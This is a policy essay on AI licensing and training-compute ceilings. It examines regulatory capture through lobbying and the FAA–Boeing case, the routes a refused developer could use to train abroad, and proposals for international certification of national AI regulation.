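AI would not speed up some parts of a review, such as trials with human volunteers or the inspection of a data centre. Applicants would also use AI, and could overwhelm examiners with long, well-written safety files. The agency would probably have to rely on a model made by one of the companies it licenses. If an OpenAI model reviewed an application from Anthropic, or the next one from OpenAI itself, someone would have to check the model's work. The agency could compare the findings of models from different companies, but an official would still have to understand the result well enough to defend a refusal in court.

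## Whether the industry would come to control its regulator

Most people who can judge a frontier model work for the companies that build them, or recently did. Critics of licensing expect an agency in that position to end up serving the companies. They usually call this regulatory capture, but they use the phrase for three different complaints:

- Established developers want licences because licences keep rivals out.
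- An agency comes to depend on developers for information and staff, and slowly adopts their view of what is safe.
- Politicians use licences to reward companies they like and punish those they don't.

Any of these could be true without the others, and each would affect a capability ceiling differently.

### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with researchers and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, but also with one current and one former congressional staffer. They showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can sway policy and asked which mattered most. They count a policy as captured only if it harms the public interest and results from industry influence.

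Interviewees discussed agenda-setting in 15 of the interviews. A company sets the agenda when it publishes a voluntary safety policy that lawmakers then take as their starting point, or when it warns that regulation would give China the lead. Interviewees discussed advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, and influence over academics, who often need the industry's money and computers, in ten. In nine, they discussed how companies withhold information about their models or release it selectively.

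Most interviewees feared that companies would win weak rules or avoid regulation altogether. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and most did not think US policy was already captured. The sample was small and not random, it left out current employees of the main developers, and the US had no licensing agency to capture. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of how often they succeed.

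*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for influence in news coverage of large international AI events. It found 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, which likens the methods to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News stories often record what a company tried without establishing whether it worked.

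### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies have spent much more on influence since those interviews. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026), only slightly more than the $5.8 million it spent in the same quarter of 2025 (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025).

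Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists early in 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

The sums for elections are larger. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to political groups tied to the industry before the 2026 midterms. Some of these groups do not disclose their donors. Others are super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

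Two networks with different aims spent this money. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. They fought hardest over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on frontier models and was running for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts $21.3 million spent for and against him. Bores lost the primary, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Most Republicans backed by either network in November's closest races lost.

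Neither network seems to have gained much in elections from its spending. Legislators may still have noticed that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing one of them for writing an AI law.

### Licences as a barrier to rivals

Applying for a licence costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so the expense is a greater burden on the small one. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of how established companies seek regulation for this reason in 1971.

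There is some evidence that leading AI companies want regulation that would hold back their competitors. OpenAI and Microsoft both proposed licences in 2023, when they were ahead. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company might want its existing practices written into law so that its competitors would have to pay for them too. Carney argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) that big companies do not need to capture AI regulations because they created them. Earle reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026) that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of using safety to shut out competitors.

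The wish to keep out competitors is a weak general explanation for AI companies' support for regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. OpenAI has asked for less licensing since 2023, and its president has helped to fund the campaign for lighter rules. Anthropic's own framework would exempt developers with modest revenue and research budgets, the very competitors that such a barrier is supposed to stop. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees also thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

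Another interviewee said AI companies were not seeking such barriers because their products were not yet a commercial success. That reason no longer holds. In September 2026, Campaign Legal Center put the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, so both have a lot to protect.

A developer with this motive could accept a strict ceiling, depending on where Congress set it. A ceiling above the best existing models would protect the leading developer only briefly, because it would have to stop there while others caught up. A ceiling below them, with an exemption for models already trained, would protect it for longer. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer, owns a model trained with 10^27 FLOP when Congress forbids new runs above 10^26. If algorithms improved at the rate of Epoch AI's best guess, competitors would need about a year to match that model lawfully. If the limit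 fell as algorithms improved, they could never match it. Larkspur's customers would probably pay higher prices, but the ceiling would still limit new training runs, and Larkspur would lobby to keep it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that schools, health care providers, lawyers and media companies would lobby a central regulator along with developers, because AI threatens their income. Many of them would want a lower cap on capability.

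### Dependence on developers for information and staff

An agency can come to favour the industry without anyone acting in bad faith. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise turn for it to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. The former staffer in Wei and colleagues' study said companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

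The industry could also gain influence through the regulator's staff. One interviewee likened AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were both independent of the industry and unlikely to join it after leaving government. Wei and colleagues also describe Cédric O, a former senior French official who had been critical of technology companies. He co-founded the AI developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

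US officials already depended on developers to help test models in 2026. OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington during the government's tests of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic promised staff and computing power for testing. This help improves the tests, but it also means officials learn about a model from the people who want to sell it.

This kind of dependence tends to raise a limit, often through arguments about what counts towards it. Suppose the limit is 10^27 FLOP and Larkspur wants to use 1.2 × 10^27, a fifth of it for post-training. If Larkspur persuades the agency not to count post-training, the official total falls to 9.6 × 10^26 and the run becomes legal. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act in similar ways, by pressing for higher compute thresholds and a broad exemption for open-source models.

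Developers also hold the best data on how quickly algorithms improve, which an agency needs in order to lower a compute ceiling. If they convinced the agency that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year when it really falls tenfold, the ceiling would be about 11 times too high after two years, without any vote to raise it. Developers could gain even more by delaying all cuts to the ceiling.

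### The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing

Aviation regulators have relied on the companies they oversee for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of aircraft makers to approve parts of a new design on its behalf. Boeing's staff did some of this work on the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators linked both crashes to MCAS, flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor.

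An international panel that included the FAA investigated the certification and published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019). According to Insurance Journal (2019), the panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the design and that those specialists knew too little about MCAS. Boeing had also put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who were approving work for the FAA. But the panel said that delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is properly engaged (AVweb, *Review Panel*). One of its main recommendations, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), was that the FAA review how many engineers it had overseeing Boeing.

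The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reported in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The office also found that the programme under which Boeing employees worked on the FAA's behalf did not ensure they were independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations.

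*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed the FAA's poor oversight on "regulatory capture". Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, which had a Republican chairman, found that Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was deciding whether the grounded plane could fly again, even though both were under intense public scrutiny. A shortage of specialists could explain much of what had gone wrong earlier, but it does not explain Boeing's influence over those tests.

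### What carries over to auditors of AI models

Several AI proposals would give similar work to private auditors. The developer whose model they examined would not employ them, which is one clear advantage over Boeing's staff. Other weaknesses would still apply, and a few are worse in AI.

A company can follow every rule and still build something dangerous. The House committee took the crashes of a compliant aircraft as proof that the rules were flawed. AI standards are much newer than aircraft standards, so an auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own safety plan could easily pass a dangerous model. ARI is right to leave judging the plan to the government.

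The 737 MAX also shows how a new product can pass as a new version of an old one. The FAA approved it by amending the certificate of an aircraft family that dated from 1967, and the inspector general found the FAA's guidance inadequate for new technology in existing models. An AI developer could take a licensed model, train it much further and present the result as an update. Under a ceiling, the auditor would have to add up all the training behind the new version and test it from scratch.

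Auditors would also depend heavily on very few clients. The US has about five frontier developers, so an auditor that works only for them must get at least 20% of its revenue from one of them, or at least half if it serves only two. ARI proposes to cap the share of revenue that an auditor may earn from a single developer, but a cap below 20% would force every auditor to find other kinds of work.

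An auditor who wants to keep a client can favour it without lying, because a model's test score depends partly on the tools used. Better tools nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on one set of programming problems. If a law set the limit between two such scores, the auditor could pass or fail the same model by choosing the tools, and could defend either choice. A compute ceiling leaves auditors much less room for this, once the law has settled what counts towards it.

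Crashes also expose bad aviation oversight, whereas bad oversight of AI may be harder to notice. If an auditor passed a model slightly above the ceiling, there might be no visible harm, and the next auditor could treat passing such models as normal.

### Licences as political favours

A politician who can influence licences has something valuable to give or withhold, and abuse is easier if officials don't have to explain their decisions. AI companies have tried to stay on good terms with the Trump administration. They were among the corporations that gave millions of dollars for the president's inauguration, according to Campaign Legal Center. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for a new White House ballroom, and that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the president's political action committee.

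None of this proves that a gift bought a decision. In June 2026 officials restricted models from both Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, and OpenAI, whose president had donated generously. But ARI complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". Without published criteria, neither companies nor honest officials can show whether a decision was fair.

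Favouritism makes a ceiling arbitrary. Suppose the law limits training runs to 10^27 FLOP but lets the president waive the limit in the national interest. The president grants a waiver to one company, Larkspur, and refuses one to a rival that has criticised the government. Larkspur trains with 10^28 FLOP while the rival obeys the limit. The country's most capable model is then well above the ceiling, however strictly the agency enforces it against everyone else. Officials could also punish a company by refusing to license a run far below the limit.

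### India's permission rule of March 2024

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. Platforms had 15 days to report on their compliance. Developers and investors in India and the US immediately protested. On 4 March Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister responsible, said the requirement was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry issued a new advisory that dropped the permission requirement but still told platforms to label such models as possibly unreliable.

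Industry pressure clearly helped to get the permission requirement removed, but under Wei and colleagues' definition this was capture only if it harmed the public. The removal looks more like a justified correction. The ministry had not defined "unreliable", a word that fits every language model, and it had set no test for applicants and no deadline for its own answer. Its legal power to demand permission was also doubtful. The advisory followed a row over how Google's Gemini chatbot answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Ministers could have used the requirement to control what AI models say about them, so removing it also took away a means of political favouritism.

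The ministry still handled the matter badly. It held no public consultation before either advisory, so outsiders cannot tell which arguments persuaded it, and it did not try to write a narrower rule for the most capable models. The requirement covered release and did not cap capability, but the episode is a warning to supporters of a cap, because a limit that rests on a ministry's letter can disappear in two weeks, whether the objections to it are good or bad.

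### Safeguards against capture

Under the conflict-of-interest rules in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, senior officials of the new agency could not own AI-related stock, could not have worked for a frontier developer in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz shared the worry about staff moving between the agency and the industry, but thought the rules might be too harsh. The ban on recent employees would exclude many of the people best able to run the agency. It seems better to hire them, keep them away from their former employer's applications and restrict where they may work afterwards, though these limits would also make a job with modest pay less attractive.

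ARI proposes that the regulator pay auditors from a fund it runs, financed by developers' fees. Auditors would rotate, and in the final stage of ARI's plan the government would assign one of the two auditors that examine each area of risk. A marked difference between their results would prompt a review. Assignment is probably the most valuable of these measures, because an auditor that the developer does not choose cannot win work from it by being lenient. But assignment does little good if the officials who assign auditors are themselves captured or under political pressure. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring them to choose at random from a list of qualified firms.

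Published decisions do most to prevent favouritism. If the agency had to publish the compute total and its reasons each time it granted or refused a licence, a refused company could compare its treatment with other companies'. Developers would object that the totals reveal their plans, and the agency would have to keep some findings secret, such as how a model helps with a weapon. Publication helps less against the agency's dependence on developers, because the published reasons may simply repeat what developers told it. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would do much to curb the industry's influence.

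A numerical limit written into the law gives officials the least discretion to yield to companies. The agency could not raise the limit under pressure, and the president could not waive it unless Congress had allowed waivers. Companies would then lobby Congress, where they already spend heavily, but they would have to win a public vote there to get the limit raised. The law would also need to define training compute and lower the limit each year by a set factor. Without that schedule, companies would only have to keep Congress from acting, because better algorithms would let them train more capable models under the same limit.

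## Whether a refused developer could train abroad

A company that cannot persuade Congress to raise a ceiling might look for somewhere the ceiling does not apply. Suppose Congress forbids new training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the agency refuses Larkspur, the imaginary American developer, permission for a run of 10^27. Larkspur could rent computing power from a foreign cloud provider, build a data centre through a foreign subsidiary, move the whole company, or sell its work to a foreign rival. US law in late 2026 does little to prevent the first three, though the government already has most of the tools to do so.

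### Where the large computers are

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the US had about 75% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers in its dataset, China about 15%, and all other countries together about 10%. The dataset covered at most a fifth of the world's total, so these shares are rough, but they suggest that a developer refused a licence would have had few places abroad to train.

The Gulf states are trying to become one of those places. In May 2025 the US and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. OpenAI and its partners planned to use 1 gigawatt of that, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Both had to accept security and reporting conditions.

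A GB300 is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100. At 40% utilisation, 35,000 GB300s would take about 11 months to perform 10^27 operations, compared with 96 days for Larkspur's own 300,000 chips. Larkspur could therefore have finished its run on one Gulf company's allotment, but only by using all of it for that time.

### What US chip rules require of foreign sites

US export rules reach most advanced AI chips, wherever they are made, because the chips depend on American technology. The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and deals with companies that cannot buy the chips but rent them in a third country.

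Under a US interim final rule on remote access to GPUs, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will supply "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Computing counts as significant at 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). About 750 H100s reach that threshold. At 40% utilisation, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers with far too little computing to train a frontier model.

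Exporters now also need a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. The rule restores an older licence requirement for several groups of countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate who owns their customers.

None of this would stop Larkspur. The know-your-customer duties are meant to reveal Chinese ownership, and the rule gives an operator no reason to refuse an order if it finds an American developer behind it. In the five countries with a high risk of diversion, chips for companies headquartered in the United States don't even need a licence, provided the exporter reports the sale.

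Much of the rule would suit a training ceiling well, though, if it had a different trigger. It continues to apply to a chip after export, so a data centre that later switches to a forbidden use needs a licence even if it was not party to the original sale. It also counts the combined capacity of linked data centres, which would make it harder to split a large run among several sites. The Commerce Department could keep these provisions and make the licence depend on the size of a training run as well as the customer's nationality. Given the rulings on agency powers described earlier, it would be wise for the department to get clear authority from Congress first.

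The government has less control over chips that have already left the country. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about such past arrangements contestable. Losing future shipments is a serious threat to an operator that wants to expand, but a data centre that already has enough chips for one forbidden training run might accept that loss.

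The rule also formally ends President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a planned worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the government never enforced. The repeal removes a special export classification for model weights too. Larkspur could therefore buy chips for a site in Norway or Japan without a licence, and no rule written for model weights would stop it from sending a partly trained model there.

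### Larkspur's four routes

Renting chips is the quickest way to train abroad. At $2 per chip-hour, a common price in 2025, 300,000 H100s for 96 days would cost about $1.4 billion. Larkspur could recover much of that by renting out its own chips at home for smaller, lawful runs.

To close this route, Congress would have to forbid Americans and American companies to train above the ceiling anywhere in the world. The law would have to state explicitly that it applies abroad, because courts presume that federal laws apply only inside the country. Congress would also need know-your-customer rules that cover Americans. Senate bill S.5616 would have required chip sellers and cloud providers to record a customer's beneficial owners and where the customer would use the product, but only for foreign customers, so Larkspur could have rented computing power in its own name without any check.

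If both rules existed, Larkspur would have to hide behind a shell company. Hiding this way can work for smuggling chips. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would be harder to hide, because it would occupy one of the world's largest data centres for months and dozens of Larkspur's staff would know about it. A wilful breach of export law can already bring 20 years in prison, and few well-paid engineers would risk a similar sentence for their employer.

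A foreign subsidiary would give Larkspur more control over the site and possibly a legal defence, because S.5616 counts a company's foreign branch as a US person but does not mention a subsidiary incorporated abroad. Congress closed the same gap in its sanctions on Iran, which since 2012 have covered foreign companies that Americans own or control, and the American parent pays the penalty. No such rule exists for training AI models.

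To build abroad, Larkspur would need another 300,000 chips, which would cost about $9 billion and need more than 400 megawatts of power, and construction could easily take a year or two. By then, if algorithms improve at Epoch AI's best-guess rate, Larkspur could lawfully train an equally capable model at home under a fixed ceiling, so it would have little reason to build abroad just for this model. It would have a much stronger reason if the ceiling fell as algorithms improved.

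If Larkspur moved abroad, it would have a foreign parent, but its US-citizen employees would remain subject to US law wherever they lived. Larkspur would also lose its exemption from the chip licence in the five diversion-risk countries. Under US tax law, a company that reincorporates abroad still counts as American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of it. The Commerce Department might also try to stop Larkspur from taking its technology abroad by sending a private letter like the one Anthropic received in June, though the legal grounds would again be open to challenge.

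The strongest deterrent would be exclusion from the American market. US prosecutors have pursued offshore companies that served American customers. In 2020 they charged the founders of BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange registered in the Seychelles, with failing to run proper checks on its American customers. The founders pleaded guilty in 2022, and President Trump pardoned them in 2025. No federal law yet bars an AI model from the US because of how much compute its developer used, though S.5616 would have covered large foreign models that Americans could use.

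Larkspur could partly get around a market ban by distilling the forbidden model into a smaller one abroad and selling Americans only the smaller model. American inspectors would struggle to apply Aguirre's rule of counting both models' compute, because they would have no access to the foreign data centre.

Existing law best covers the last route, a sale to a foreign rival. A committee of federal agencies reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and can recommend that the president block one on national security grounds. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 also bars Americans from many investments in Chinese companies that develop models with more than 10^25 FLOP. Neither would stop a French or Japanese developer from hiring Larkspur's best researchers, who would bring much of what they know about training. The new employer could then train above the ceiling without Larkspur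 breaking any law.

| Route | Rule that could stop it | Whether it exists in late 2026 | Cost of using or hiding the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a foreign cloud | Ban on Americans training above the ceiling anywhere; customer checks | No ban; checks look for Chinese ownership | About $1.4 billion in rent; prison risk if Congress adds a ban |
| Build through a subsidiary | The same ban, extended to companies that Americans control; conditions on chip exports | No ban; chip licences only for some countries | About $9 billion for chips, and a year or two |
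| Move the company | Exclusion from the US market; limits on exporting technology | No exclusion; export limits uncertain | Loss of staff, chips and possibly American customers |
| Sell to a foreign rival | Review of foreign purchases; investment rules | Yes, but they do not cover hiring | Low, if the rival hires the researchers |

### Whether companies carry out threats to leave

AI companies have often warned that regulation would drive them away. In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI opened an office in Dublin that year, and in July 2025 it agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta, which had withheld some Llama models from Europe in 2024, refused to sign the code but did not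 leave the European market.

OpenAI warned in August 2024 that California's SB 1047 could push engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it would apply to any developer doing business in California, so moving its head office would not exempt a company. The governor vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested. A year later he signed a milder law on transparency, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

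*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. That may be partly right, but Britain had no law on frontier models, so its 7% must have other causes, such as data protection rules or a company's own priorities. The EU's AI Act could explain only part of the European figure. Delaying a launch doesn't affect where a developer trains.

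These cases are weak evidence about a cap on capability, because the laws required reports, tests and safeguards but would not have stopped a company from building its next model. A company that was stopped would have much more to gain from leaving. Manus, a start-up known for its AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and dismissed most of its Chinese staff, so AI companies can move quickly when they have a strong enough reason. But Manus relied on other companies' models and did not have to leave a giant data centre behind.

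Larkspur would probably try to move the training run before it moved the company, because renting data centres abroad would let it keep its head office, staff and customers. A ceiling that covered only data centres in the United States would be easy to avoid, so the ban on Americans training elsewhere matters more than any measure to keep companies from relocating.

### Britain's lack of leverage

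Hardly anyone in Britain trains frontier models, though the country has experts who test them. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, examines this problem and lists ten gaps in British law. The government has no statutory right to examine a model, no power to halt its deployment and too little control over training and in-house use. The AI Security Institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee also notes that firms in the US and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

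In October, the government had already proposed one way to regulate developers abroad, in a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith explains that if a British energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, even if it had no presence in Britain. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems, require it to run its own tests and penalise it if it refused. Smith objects that the government introduced such broad powers late in the bill's passage, leaving Parliament little time to examine them.

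The clause gives Britain influence over foreign developers through their British customers. Ministers would gain information and some bargaining power, but a company in California would not need British permission to train a model. The ultimate penalty, exclusion from the British market, would cut a developer off from about 3% of the world economy. The US accounts for about a quarter, so exclusion from the American market would be far more costly.

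Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, opposes even a duty to test models before release. He told the BBC on 6 December that Britain might pass a law and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also argued that no country could pass such a law alone. Officials also worry that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

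Reynolds's recent example of lost access doesn't quite support his argument. In September the White House ordered American developers to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials, and Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the Trump administration reversed the decision in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister. Britain had passed no frontier AI law when it lost access, so avoiding such a law does not guarantee that its testers will keep seeing new models. The European figures also suggest that developers still release most models on time in places with stricter rules.

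Reynolds would be right, however, about a capability ceiling. If Britain banned every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, British hospitals and banks would lose the most capable models while developers in the US went on training them. The ban would also do little about Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Britain could limit which models its residents may lawfully use, but it would have almost no effect on which models exist.

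Prime Minister Andy Burnham is seeking an international agreement. On 30 November he told MPs that humans must stay in control of AI and set out principles of control, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He wants to use these principles to start discussion of global guardrails during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The principles do not include a limit on training, but a country in Britain's position could obtain one only by persuading the countries where developers train to agree to it.

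### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to make licensing work across borders. Their twelve authors came mostly from universities and research institutes, and two worked at Microsoft. They would have governments set up an International AI Organization to judge whether each country's AI regulation meets a common standard. The scheme has four parts:

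1. The organisation sets minimum standards. These could require each country to license frontier models above a level such as 10^24 FLOP, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Each government licenses its own developers. The organisation checks the country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the country if both are good enough.
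3. Certified countries refuse to import products that contain or depend on AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them chips.
4. To stay certified, a country must put those trade bans into its own law.

The fourth part is the cleverest because it makes enforcement the default. Countries often fail to punish one another for breaking an agreement, since each hopes another will take on the burden. Here the bans would apply even if a government did nothing, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. Aviation and shipping regulators use related methods, and the Financial Action Task Force, an international body, publishes lists of countries whose controls against money laundering are too weak.

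Trager and colleagues don't propose a ceiling, but members could add one to the standard. Larkspur would then find it much harder to train abroad. A cloud provider in a certified country could not lawfully rent chips for an unlicensed run. A Larkspur subsidiary there, the company itself if it relocated, or a rival that hired its staff would face the same limit as Larkspur does at home. If Larkspur moved to an uncertified country, it would struggle to buy chips or sell its products in the main markets.

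A shared ceiling would need closer checks than a shared duty to test models. Every country would have to count training compute the same way, and the organisation would need to know how fast algorithms were improving. Trager and colleagues give the example of an advance that makes training ten times more efficient. A government could reveal a valuable secret to its rivals by reporting the advance. They note that regulators could estimate efficiency from a model's compute and test scores without learning the algorithm, which would solve much of the problem.

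The import ban would be difficult to enforce on goods made with AI. A customs officer can't tell by looking at a medicine whether its maker used a forbidden model to design it. Smaller countries might also lack competent inspectors, though the organisation could inspect firms for them. The plan's most serious gap as a capability cap is that it covers only civilian AI, so a government could have its military or intelligence service build a model far above the limit and still keep its certificate.

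### A rival that will not join

The plan works best against small countries that want access to large markets. China has a large domestic market and its own developers and chip industry. The US has also already restricted China's access to advanced chips for reasons unrelated to training licences, so threatening to cut them off would give China little new incentive to join.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent members of the UN Security Council disagree more about AI than they did about nuclear power or aviation. A government might suspect inspectors of trying to learn its companies' secrets, so their plan leaves inspection of the leading firms to national regulators. This protects the secrets but makes suspicions of cheating more likely and harder to disprove. They also warn that if one key country left, others might follow until the arrangement weakened or collapsed.

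If China stayed out, a low ceiling would be risky for the countries that accepted it. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about ten months on 10,000 H100s, so Chinese developers would not need to match American computing power to pass the limit. They could catch up with and then overtake American companies that had stopped there. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that even the much milder American limits on releases and exports could let Chinese competitors win.

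Supporters of a ceiling can answer that China has its own reasons to agree to one. Trager and colleagues think the major powers share an interest in preventing global catastrophes and in keeping smaller groups from using AI to threaten them. A Chinese leader who believed that a sufficiently capable model might escape human control would gain nothing by building it first. The US could also offer to relax its chip controls if China joined, which might work better than another threat. But a leader who thought the danger small, or expected the US to cheat, would probably refuse.

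A few countries could begin without China. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a small group of major players could create the organisation and use trade to draw in others. Allies would trust one another with more information and could agree sooner. Since the US and its allies have most of the world's advanced chips, such a group could close nearly all of Larkspur's routes to training abroad. It would still have to set the ceiling with China's likely progress in mind, or allow members to raise it if a Chinese developer passed it. Either way, the ceiling would depend partly on China, even though China had never agreed to it.
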